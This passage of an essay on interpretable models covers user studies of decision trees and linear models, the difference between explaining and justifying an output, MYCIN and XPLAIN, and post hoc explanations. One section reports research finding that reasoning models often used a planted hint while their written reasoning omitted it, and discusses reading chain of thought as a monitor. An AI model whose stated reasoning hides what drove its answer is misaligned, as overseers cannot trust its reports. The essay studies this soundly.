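People did worst with the tree in both studies. Bell and colleagues explain that participants often picked the input at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, even though the instructions told them which inputs mattered most. If the refused applicant read the loan tree this way, they would think the default test mattered most, although it made no difference to their refusal. The logical work on redundant paths predicts that readers may make this kind of mistake, and the housing study offers some evidence that they do.

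However, the task was a poor test of whether people understood the models. With the random forest alone, the screen shaded each input by importance, so participants could answer by finding the darkest row, without knowing how the forest worked. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question confused some people, because they saw a single student or house but were asked about the whole model.

In the questionnaires, participants in both studies found the interpretable models significantly more confusing than the black boxes, and those in the housing study also felt they understood these models less well. Bell and colleagues say in their discussion that the two groups did not differ on any of the four measures, but their table of results contradicts this for the questionnaires.

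They suspect that extra information overloads people. About a third of responses described the system as confusing, and in the education study the confused participants were much worse at predicting its output. The random forest alone was an exception, since even confused people did well with it, but that group had only 14 people. Confusion and poor predictions could also be linked because people who find such tasks hard tend to say so.

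These studies give reason to doubt that everyone who sees a tree diagram or a formula will find it helpful. They do not refute Rudin's claim that a readable model gives faithful explanations, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether readers understand the model.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

Rudin also expects readers to notice when a model leaves out something important. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The researchers chose the weights and apartments so that all versions almost always showed the same predictions. Any difference in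 people's behaviour therefore came from the display.

The version with two inputs added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw these two weights were the best at predicting the model's output, but people who saw all eight weights were worse at it than those who saw none. A linear model's formula can therefore stop helping an untrained reader with only eight inputs.

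To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't:

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did people who saw the weights correct less? |
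|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to predict the model's output first | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, but a message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

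The researchers considered two explanations. One was that guessing the model's prediction could have influenced people's own estimates. In the first two experiments, people wrote down this guess before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed more accurately, which for this apartment meant writing down a price that was too high. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, where people skipped this step. The researchers therefore favour the other explanation, that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, since the warning drew attention back to the rooms.

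The result may depend on how unusual the case is. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's price. In an unplanned analysis, however, their estimates were further from the true price.

The experiments also show how a readable model can help. The researchers found the flawed case by seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Lage and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine, which Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Careful inspection revealed the error, which arose because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and so lowered their death rate.

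Readable weights can help an expert who looks for faults in advance, but they can distract someone who has to judge one case after another. A bank might benefit more from having an analyst spend a day checking its decision tree for absurd loan decisions than from showing the tree to every loan officer on screen. However, the evidence that readable weights help experts find faults is anecdotal, while the evidence about case-by-case judgement comes from randomised experiments.

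### Making better decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how close people's own estimates came to the true prices. For ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one. Which version they had made no meaningful difference in the first experiment, but in the second, those who saw all eight weights did worse than the rest. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

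It would have been useful, then, if people had followed a readable model more closely on ordinary apartments. They didn't. The third experiment tested this with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1,000,000 and changes their estimate to 900,000 has moved halfway to the model's prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. People who saw the model with two visible weights moved no further toward its predictions than people who saw the opaque model with eight inputs.

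This is the best evidence from the four projects on whether simple models improve decisions, and it is discouraging. But it concerns laypeople pricing apartments with one linear model, and the researchers warn that decision trees, trained professionals or other subjects might give different results. They also note that organisations may be more willing to adopt a model they can read. If a readable model helps people as much as an opaque one, wider use of readable models could improve decisions overall.

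### Feeling that one understands

People's confidence in a model is a poor guide to how closely they follow its predictions. In the first apartment experiment, participants were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the model with two visible weights than in the opaque model with eight inputs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence disappeared.

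In the alien experiments, ratings of difficulty mostly increased with the time people took. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore use ratings as an easier alternative to measuring performance. But they add that participants earned the same amount however long they took, so people may have disliked slow questions because those questions lowered their hourly pay. The housing study is another reason for caution, because people called the tree more confusing than the random forest with SHAP, but their predictions with the two were not significantly different.

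Some studies suggest that people can prefer larger models or understand them better. Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied how much of a recommendation system an explanation covered. Participants needed fairly complete explanations to understand the system accurately. This is compatible with the finding that extra rules take longer to read, because a longer text can teach the reader more.

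Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Bell and colleagues cite it as evidence that understanding falls as complexity rises. The experiment measured how understandable people said the models were, not how well they used them. Piltaver and colleagues suggest that its simple trees may have seemed hard to understand because they contradicted what participants already knew.

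That could happen with the loan tree. Someone who knows that banks care about savings may be baffled that the tree leaves them out. A larger tree that includes savings might make more sense to this person, even if it takes longer to follow. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) use plausibility to argue against assuming that simpler rule sets are always more interpretable. But a plausible model can be wrong, and customers might prefer the bank's larger tree even if it used savings in a way that predicted repayment badly.

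### Why the findings differ

The tree came first in Slack and colleagues' study and last in one of Bell and colleagues' tasks mainly because the tasks differed. Slack and colleagues asked people to follow a path, which a tree diagram makes easy. Bell and colleagues asked which input mattered most overall, which a diagram doesn't show directly. They also needed questions that people could answer about a random forest without running it. Such questions are less favorable to a model whose main advantage is that people can run it by hand.

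Participants worked out the outputs of linear models well in the apartment experiments and less well in the study by Slack and colleagues. The two-input apartment model had round weights and familiar inputs, and participants only had to get close to its prediction. Slack and colleagues used decimal weights and inputs called "a" to "e", and an arithmetic slip could turn a "yes" into a "no". Both models were linear, so the difference probably came from the inputs, the numbers and the scoring.

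Results on model size depend partly on the readers. Lage and colleagues kept only people who passed the practice questions and told them to put accuracy first. These participants handled longer rules by taking more time. Huysmans and colleagues tested inexperienced users, who were less accurate with larger models.

Recent work has not resolved these differences. Upadhya and Cohen take their limit of six tests per path from earlier work on compact trees. *Literati*, from September 2026, argues that keeping the number of nodes small helps people most when they work out a tree's output by hand. Slack and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they are for ordinary trees, while *Literati* and Upadhya and Cohen's paper both use trees that branch on curves. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, a new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. An experiment would be needed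 to find out whether a curve slows readers more than the tests it replaces.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a paper about models for video streaming, uses a language model instead of human readers to judge which of two trees is easier to understand. Another of the paper's prompts tells the language model that trees with fewer layers are easier to understand. If its judgments rest on the same assumption, they can't test it. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) studied people's preferences about how interpretable solutions to combinatorial optimisation problems are, rather than trained models. In an analysis that included 73 participants, it reports a significant link between those preferences and the complexity of the solutions.

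### What a decisive study would need

To compare simple and opaque models fairly, a study would have to keep the predictions the same and change only what people see, as the apartment experiments did. It would need at least a small tree, a large tree, a linear model, an opaque model with post hoc explanations, and a group with no model. Each participant would have to predict outputs, rate their own understanding, look for errors, and make decisions that researchers could check against actual outcomes. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether the people who felt they understood the model also caught its mistakes.

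The study would also need many participants. Suppose about 70 per cent of people predict either model's output correctly, and each person answers one question about one model. The researchers would then need about 1,440 people per model to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the two success rates differ by less than five percentage points. Bell and colleagues analysed 160 answers for each group of models, which is too few to support a claim that two models are equally easy to understand.

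Experiments that test whether people notice errors in explanations need to vary the errors, because participants can learn to recognise a test. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants used decision trees and other explanations to decide whether to follow a digital assistant's suggestions. The bad explanations contained an irrelevant consideration, such as rush-hour traffic. A few participants said that memorising the correct explanations was easier than learning the rule for spotting bad ones. The researchers changed the explanations and tried them on 12 more people, none of whom managed to memorise them.

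The readers would have to include loan officers with time to learn the model, inspectors who want to understand all of it, and applicants who see it once. The study could show one group of applicants the full path through the tree and another group the minimal reason, then ask both which changes would have got them the loan. None of the four projects made this comparison, which would directly test whether an unnecessary condition misleads the reader.

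## How explaining an output differs from justifying it

Neither the path through the loan tree nor the minimal reason shows whether the bank was right to refuse the applicant. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason for human actions, and this distinction helps separate explaining an output from justifying it.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. His doctor could test him, but John can't be bothered to go. He knows that the transfusion service will test his blood and tell him if he has the disease, so he gives blood at the donation van that visits his university every month.

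John's motivating reason, the consideration that moved him to act, is that he wants to know whether he is ill. Anyone who knows this understands why he gave blood. Babic and colleagues follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in defining a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an act. John has a normative reason to give blood, since it is an effective way to get tested. But he knows the doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he should have gone to the doctor.

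People can have a motivating reason without a normative one, and vice versa. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason to jump, but he has no normative reason to. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate him because he doesn't know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) describes Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes this will destroy them. His hatred and superstition explain his action but don't justify it.

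The same consideration can be both a motivating reason and a normative one. If a healthy donor gives blood because hospitals need it, the need motivates the donor and counts in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues quote Jonathan Dancy, who says he calls a reason "motivating" or "normative" only to indicate whether he is discussing what moved someone or whether the reason is a good one.

When someone had several reasons to act, it can be hard to tell which one they acted on. John, for example, might also have known that hospitals were short of blood. Babic and colleagues follow Donald Davidson, who held that reasons can be causes, and describe the actual reason as the one without which the person would not have acted. If John would have walked past the van after a clear result from his doctor, the shortage wasn't his actual reason. Babic and colleagues add that their argument doesn't depend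 on whether reasons are causes.

People can often judge a decision without knowing what motivated the person who made it. In another of their examples, a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. The judge may personally want to protect wetlands, but that doesn't affect whether the interpretation is persuasive. To assess it, lawyers would look at whether wetlands connect to rivers, for instance, or at what the law's drafters intended.

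*Explaining Reasons*, a paper on the meaning of the word "reason", analyses a normative reason as an explanation of why an act would be good in some way. On this view, justifying an act is a form of explaining, but it explains why the act would be good instead of why the person did it. John's two questions are still different, but the analysis shows why people so easily use "explain" for both.

### Does a model have motivating reasons?

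A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as one that a person takes to favour an act and that guides them in doing it. For example, a loan officer who wants to avoid losses may believe that people with low incomes often fail to repay, take this to favour refusing an applicant with a low income, and refuse for that reason.

Some things affect the officer's decision without being reasons in this sense. Suppose hunger makes the officer impatient just before lunch, and the officer refuses more applicants as a result. Hunger then helps explain the refusals, but the officer doesn't think it counts against the applicants and may not know it has any effect.

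The income of 1,100 euros affects the loan tree's output in much the same way as hunger affects the officer. The computer compares 1,100 with 1,200 and follows the branch for incomes below 1,200. It has no aim of avoiding losses and no beliefs about borrowers, so it can't treat a low income as counting in favour of anything. The output therefore has a cause but no motivating reason.

People often understand machines by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This can be useful for a chess program, whose moves are easier to predict by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by following its calculations. It doesn't help with the loan tree, because reading the tree's two tests is simpler than attributing desires to it.

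Miller reports another of Dennett's distinctions, which fits the tree better. "Why?" can mean "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, or "what for?", which asks for a purpose. Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, but ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. The tree contains a "how come?" answer for why an applicant with 1,100 euros was refused. Any "what for?" answer is about the people at the bank, who adopted the tree to reduce losses or save staff time.

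This affects how to read Babic and colleagues' claim that post hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but usually don't. They say their criticism doesn't depend on attributing mental states to machines, although the claim, taken literally, would require opaque models to have motives. Their point still holds if "motivating reason" means what actually produced the output, which is also the sense of "explanation" that matters for the loan tree.

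### Reasons to believe an output and reasons to act on it

To justify an output, a bank may have to show that a prediction is likely to be true, that a decision is right, or both. The loan tree's output, "refuse", is a decision based on a prediction about whether the applicant would repay.

Suppose that 30 per cent of past borrowers in the applicant's position failed to repay. On this evidence the bank should believe that the applicant would probably repay, because 70 per cent did. But suppose each repaid loan earns the bank 300 euros and each failed loan loses it 1,000. The average result of lending to such people is then

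0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −90 euros

The bank has a financial reason to refuse an applicant it believes will probably repay. If a repaid loan earns G and a failed loan loses L, lending loses money on average when the chance of failure is above G / (G + L). Here that limit is 300 / 1,300, or about 23 per cent. If the bank earned 500 euros on each repaid loan, the limit would be 33 per cent, and the bank should lend to the same applicant on the same evidence about repayment.

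An algorithm that only counted wrong predictions would mark this applicant's leaf "grant", since most people in it repay. The bank would have to specify how much worse a failed loan is than turning away someone who would have repaid. If many people below the cut-off work part-time because they care for relatives, the bank also has to weigh its losses against the unfairness of refusing them loans.

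Good reasons to believe a prediction also may not justify acting on it. Babic and colleagues mention a neural network, developed at Stanford University, that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Good test results would support believing its predictions, but whether a hospital should tell a patient about one also depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy, and on how the news would disrupt their remaining time.

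Biran and McKeown generate justifications that give people reasons for belief. In their experiment, these justifications significantly improved people's ability to tell whether predictions were accurate. Babic and colleagues are mainly concerned with action, and ask whether there is an acceptable ethical case for how using a model distributes benefits and harms.

### Explained or not, justified or not

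A refusal can be explained, justified, both or neither, because it can have a cause without good grounds, or good grounds that nobody connects to its cause. In the table below, a refusal is explained if the bank tells the applicant about the income test, and justified if good reasons support it, whether or not the bank mentions them.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | The bank sends the applicant the path, and recent records show that lending at this income usually loses money. | The bank sends the path, but the cut-off comes from loans made during a recession and no longer predicts losses. |
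| **Not explained** | The bank keeps the tree secret, but an auditor confirms from recent records that such loans usually lose money. | The bank keeps the tree secret, and the cut-off comes from the recession. |

An applicant judged by an outdated cut-off gets the same letter as one judged by a sound cut-off. Both letters are true, and only the repayment records, not the tree, show which cut-off is outdated.

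The auditor's case is the one that divides philosophers and lawyers, because some think good grounds are enough even if the applicant never learns what produced the refusal. Whether the bank has shared its grounds also makes a practical difference to the applicant, who may otherwise have no way of knowing that the refusal is justified.

A statement can also sound like a reason but neither explain nor justify a decision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes an example that Babic gave at a conference in 2022. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That may fit the facts of this case and many others in which prisoners wear orange. But it is only a story made up afterwards to match the outcome, and shirt color would be a terrible ground for keeping anyone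 in prison.

### Three questions in one "why"

The bank could take the applicant's question "Why was I refused?" to be about the tree's output, how training produced the tree, or whether the tree's cut-off is a good reason to refuse someone.

Someone can answer the question about the output by reading the tree, which refuses anyone with an income below 1,200 euros. The applicant's income is 1,100 euros.

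To find out why the tree uses 1,200 and not some other number, someone has to look at the training data and the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm had only nine past borrowers with at most one default:

| Monthly income in euros | Repaid? |
|---|---|
| 900 | no |
| 1,000 | no |
| 1,100 | yes |
| 1,150 | no |
| 1,180 | no |
| 1,200 | yes |
| 1,300 | yes |
| 1,400 | no |
| 1,600 | yes |

The algorithm tries each income as a cut-off, refuses everyone below it, and counts the mistakes. A cut-off of 1,200 makes two: it refuses the borrower with 1,100, who repaid, and grants a loan to the borrower with 1,400, who didn't. Now suppose that the borrowers with 1,150 and 1,180 had repaid after all:

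| Cut-off | Mistakes with the original records | Mistakes if those two had repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,150 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,180 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,300 | 3 | 5 |

None of the cut-offs missing from the table does better than the best one in either column. With the original records, the algorithm chooses 1,200. If two people had repaid, it would have chosen 1,100, and the applicant would have got the loan. So the applicant was refused partly because two strangers didn't repay their debts, and reading the finished tree wouldn't reveal this. A real bank would use far more records, so any two would affect the cut-off less, but the tree would still contain only the resulting number.

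Even a complete history of the training doesn't establish whether the bank should use an income threshold of 1,200 euros to decide who gets a loan. The records give some support for the threshold, because borrowers with low incomes failed to repay more often. But Miller found that people are rarely satisfied by a statistical pattern unless they also learn what causes it. Perhaps people with less than 1,200 euros have too little left after paying rent. That would justify the threshold better than the pattern alone, and it would also show which applicants the justification doesn't cover, such as someone who lives rent-free with their parents. Repayment data can't establish whether it is fair for the bank to treat that applicant like the others to save itself the trouble of asking.

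A simple model makes it easier to explain how an output was reached, but not to explain how training produced the model or to justify the cut-off it uses. A bank using a decision tree could supply the training records and a memo defending the cut-off, but it could do the same with a neural network.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Computer scientists ran into this limit with expert systems, programs that gave advice using rules that experts had helped to write. Researchers at Stanford University developed one such system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to help doctors diagnose infections and choose antibiotics. They wanted doctors to accept its advice, so they built it to show its reasoning.

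A doctor who didn't see the point of a question from MYCIN could type "WHY". *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the doctor types "WHY", MYCIN displays a rule that uses the answer to work out whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. After a second "WHY", it displays a rule that uses that result to work out whether the patient has taken steroids, and after a third, a rule by which steroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, point to certain bacteria. MYCIN answered every "WHY" by looking up which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude.

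These answers were faithful because the program used those rules. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, discovered the answers' weakness when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule, in simplified form, was that a doctor should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient less than 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he "knew what all the words meant" but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

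The grounds for the rule involve several steps that MYCIN did not contain:

- Tetracycline binds to material in a child's growing bones.
- This permanently discolours the child's teeth.
- Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
- So doctors shouldn't give the drug to young children.

The rule is very easy to read, since it has one condition and one conclusion, and a patient's age is as familiar an input as income. It is also easy to follow without the steps that justify it, which Clancey thinks is why they were missing. The steps are the same for every child, so neither the program nor an experienced doctor needs to go through them each time. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't say why the rules were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively.

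The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in a difficult situation because they can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether tetracycline would stain the child's teeth or kill the child, but one who knows that the danger is stained teeth can weigh it against a life-threatening infection that no other available drug would treat.

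The list of steps also shows that reasons for believing become reasons for acting only when combined with a value judgement. A laboratory could check the claims about bones and teeth, but a doctor couldn't decide what to do from those facts without also judging that discoloured teeth are undesirable. Clancey notes that people feel no need to ask why nobody wants black teeth. The corresponding judgement for the loan tree, that the bank's losses matter more than the applicant's need for a loan, is much easier to dispute.

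No justification is ever complete, because someone can ask for the reasons behind each step. Asking how tetracycline binds to bone, for example, soon leads to theories of chemical bonding. Clancey argues that a justification can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts, so how far it has to go depends on the listener and their purpose. Some rules also need more support than others. "If the patient is male, he is not pregnant" needs almost none, while a rule about the cause of a disease needs an account of the process. Some medical rules rest only on the knowledge that two things tend to occur together, as does the loan tree's income test.

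A satisfying account can also be false. To remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, medical students used to imagine that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this story, but Clancey says it still works as a memory aid. The rule is good, but the story doesn't give a true reason for following it.

Reading the rules could mislead people about what each part was for. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there because MYCIN's developers assumed that children are not alcoholics, and checking age first spared the doctor a pointless question. A reader could easily think that age was evidence for the diagnosis. If a student asked why MYCIN had considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer was often that the program tried its rules in numerical order.

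Clancey wrote that he used "explain" and "justify" synonymously, though he meant making something clear more than showing it to be right. He had once thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which should describe what was wrong with the previous version of the model and how people had been using it. That suits a bank that revises its loan tree every year, but a rationale that only compares the new tree with the old one could miss a flaw they share.

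### XPLAIN and the missing grounds

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build a program that could supply such grounds. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he compares the problem to that of a cook who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmer needs the grounds to write the program, but the program runs just as well without them.

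Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a common heart drug. Too much digitalis is poisonous, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. In 1979 he asked medical students and doctors in training to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

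The existing program could translate its own code into English. When a user asked how it checked for high calcium, it printed that it would set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. This was accurate but left out the fact that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The translations also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, which Swartout thought would confuse doctors more than help them.

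His new system, XPLAIN, didn't start from finished code. Swartout gave it two kinds of medical knowledge, and a program-writing component used them to write the advisor:

- Facts about causes, for example that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and so can too much digitalis.
- Principles about what to do, for example that if a patient has a condition that worsens a drug's harmful effects, the dose should be lower.

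The component searched the facts for everything that matched a principle. Low potassium and high calcium both matched this one, so it wrote a separate check for each. It also recorded which fact and principle had led to each piece of code. When a doctor asked why the advisor had asked for the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN used this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm. The explanation added that the advisor would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low.

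This is a much better answer than a translation of the code, and it covers two of the three meanings of "why". It gives both the origin of the check and a medical ground for it, which coincide because the system derived the check from medical grounds. But it gives no ground for the size of the reduction, and it can be no better than the facts Swartout entered. If one of those facts were false, XPLAIN would present it just as fluently.

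A similar record for the loan tree would be less useful. The algorithm chose the cut-off by counting mistakes, not by deriving it from any claim about rent or hardship. The record would therefore show only that a cut-off of 1,200 made two mistakes and every other cut-off made at least three. This gives some reason to believe the tree's predictions, but it isn't a reason why income should matter. Machine learning lets developers build models without first working out such reasons, which saves them much effort but leaves them with fewer reasons to give when someone asks.

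### How machine-learning authors use the terms

The vocabulary of explanation became less settled when machine learning revived interest in the subject. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticizes machine learning for giving "explanation" a new purpose, although the word already had a fairly well-defined meaning in law, philosophy and the social sciences. It cites a study by Miller and colleagues, who found that no paper on a reading list about explainable AI used social-science research on explanation.

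Researchers also use "justification" inconsistently. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, found that some authors, including Biran and McKeown, treat it as a synonym for explanation, while others treat it as a part of explanation. A third group distinguishes the two. It includes Xie and colleagues, who designed CheXplain, a system to help doctors interpret chest X-rays. For them, an explanation concerns what the system does internally, such as how it processes the pixels, while a justification uses information from outside the image, such as the patient's history, how common a disease is, or similar X-rays from other patients. They found that doctors often wanted this outside information more than an account of the processing.

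That preference makes sense for a doctor diagnosing a patient. If the patient's history fits the system's diagnosis, the doctor has more reason to believe it, however the system reached it. An engineer who wants to know why the system keeps missing a certain disease would need the account of its processing instead.

Xie's division is close to the one Miller adopts from Biran and Cotton, but Miller also says that explaining and justifying may compete. He suggests that if an explanation is meant to win someone's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. It might then be better to offer a less likely explanation that they find more convincing.

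Freiesleben and König object to this kind of aim. They criticise papers that promote an explanation method by showing that it highlights the parts of a picture a person would look at. Such highlights make the model seem to work for sensible reasons, but how sensible they look has no bearing on whether the model used those parts. In their view, an explanation should help people decide whether to trust a model, and a method that researchers have adjusted to please people can't do this. Some methods "explain" a prediction without access to the model beyond that prediction, so their explanations can at best be guesses about what produced it.

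People also often give good reasons for what they did without reporting their actual reasons, which they may not even know. Freiesleben and König accept this about people but think researchers should hold machines to a higher standard and aim for explanations that match the real process. The loan tree easily meets this standard because anyone can read its process. The standard is harder to meet when nobody can read the process but the system still produces fluent reasons.

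### When a language model writes out its reasons

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Suppose the bank asks one to judge the applicant, and it writes that 1,100 euros a month would leave too little for the repayments, then recommends a refusal. This may be a good reason to refuse. But if the bank changes only the applicant's name and the model now recommends a loan, then the name affected the recommendation and the written reasoning didn't mention it, so the reasoning may have justified the refusal without explaining it.

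Researchers at Anthropic used this kind of comparison in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint had affected it, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

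These figures show that the text often omitted something that mattered, not that the rest of it was false or played no part in producing the answer. The models date from early 2025, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. The researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) took a similar view and urged developers to preserve whatever faithfulness written reasoning has. It argued that on hard enough tasks, models have to write out intermediate steps to reach an answer, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. Because this text helps produce the answer, it is more likely to reveal what the answer depended on than a short explanation of a loan decision that the model could have made without writing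 the explanation.

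## The view that a justified system needs no explanation

A bank that uses a large neural network to decide on applications may be unable to give a refused applicant a faithful explanation. Babic and colleagues think it can still be right to use the network. They argue that people can trust a model nobody understands if it is reliable and someone can give an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using it.

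They still favour small models for critical decisions where developers can build them, although they expect the developers of the largest models to keep using those. For a model that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index, they consider both explaining and justifying "less of a concern". That seems right about explaining, but MYCIN's tetracycline rule was just as easy to read, and doctors still needed grounds for following it.

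### Why post hoc explanations fall short

An applicant who asks why an opaque model refused them expects a motivating reason, meaning whatever actually led to the decision. Babic and colleagues think post hoc methods such as SHAP can't supply one.

SHAP adapts a technique from game theory for dividing up a joint result. In their illustration, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs 20 dollars in total. If Alice orders it, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs 5. The technique averages each person's cost over the two orders:

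Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars
Bob: (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50 dollars

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs, as passengers might split a taxi fare. The split can be fair without showing who ordered the taxi. Similarly, the shares that SHAP assigns to income and debt can add up to an applicant's score without describing how the network calculated it.

An explanation based on an approximation of the model doesn't provide a good normative reason either, because the approximation doesn't reliably identify what matters morally. The applicant gets neither the cause of the refusal nor a justification for it, and may trust the bank even less after discovering this.

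*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argues that they can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, adds that some post hoc methods, such as counterfactual explanations, are correct about what they cover. So these methods are more useful than Babic and colleagues suggest, although none reveals the whole process.

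### Trust without understanding

People can trust something without understanding how it works. Paracetamol relieves pain, and people have trusted it for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it works. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to clinical trials and to the institutions that approve and monitor drugs, but they admit that institutions can abuse it.

They also describe a simple, transparent rule for allocating donated organs. It uses legitimate factors and weighs them properly, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less. Understanding a system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it.

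The paracetamol example works best where a trial can measure the result that matters. A trial can record whether pain stops, but it can't measure whether a loan refusal was fair until someone decides what fairness requires. In the sports car example, people could object to the car only because they could see it in the rule, a point that defenders of explanation emphasize.

The philosopher Robbins argues in a 2019 paper that requiring explanations from machine learning defeats the purpose of using it. In his view, an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead. Babic and colleagues share his focus on the decision rather than on whoever made it, but they reject this argument because a law school, for example, might agree to consider only college grades and an admission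 test and still need machine learning to find out how much weight to give each. Buijsman, who also discusses Robbins's paper, points out that people can judge whether someone drives well without being able to write down the rules of good driving.

### What an appeal judge reviews

Babic and colleagues point to the American federal courts as an example of their view. An appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, including its opinion of whether a witness was credible, and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. An appeal judge who suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police still decides the appeal on the written reasons. Several legal routes can lead to the same decision, and the trial judge may not know what caused it.

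They allow an exception for evidence of a bribe. A bribed judge could write an excellent opinion, so the exception shows that, at least in extreme cases, courts care about what produced the decision as well as the quality of the reasons.

The comparison is also weak because a trial judge writes reasons for their own decision, whereas a bank's staff would have to write reasons for an output they didn't choose. Those reasons might justify the output for this applicant but have no influence on how the network treats the next one. The bank can partly address this by checking whether the network's outputs fit the stated reasons across many applicants, and Babic and colleagues recommend checks of this kind.

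### The kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient whom an automated system has placed low in a queue for donated kidneys. To justify his position, they would consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good-quality life he would gain compared with other patients. They might also insist that race, ethnicity and religion never count, whatever the consequences.

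They then imagine an extreme queue of 100 patients:

| Positions | Patients | Age | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 50 White patients | 51 to 60 | poor |
| 51 to 100 | 50 Black patients, with Tom at 57 | 21 to 30 | good |

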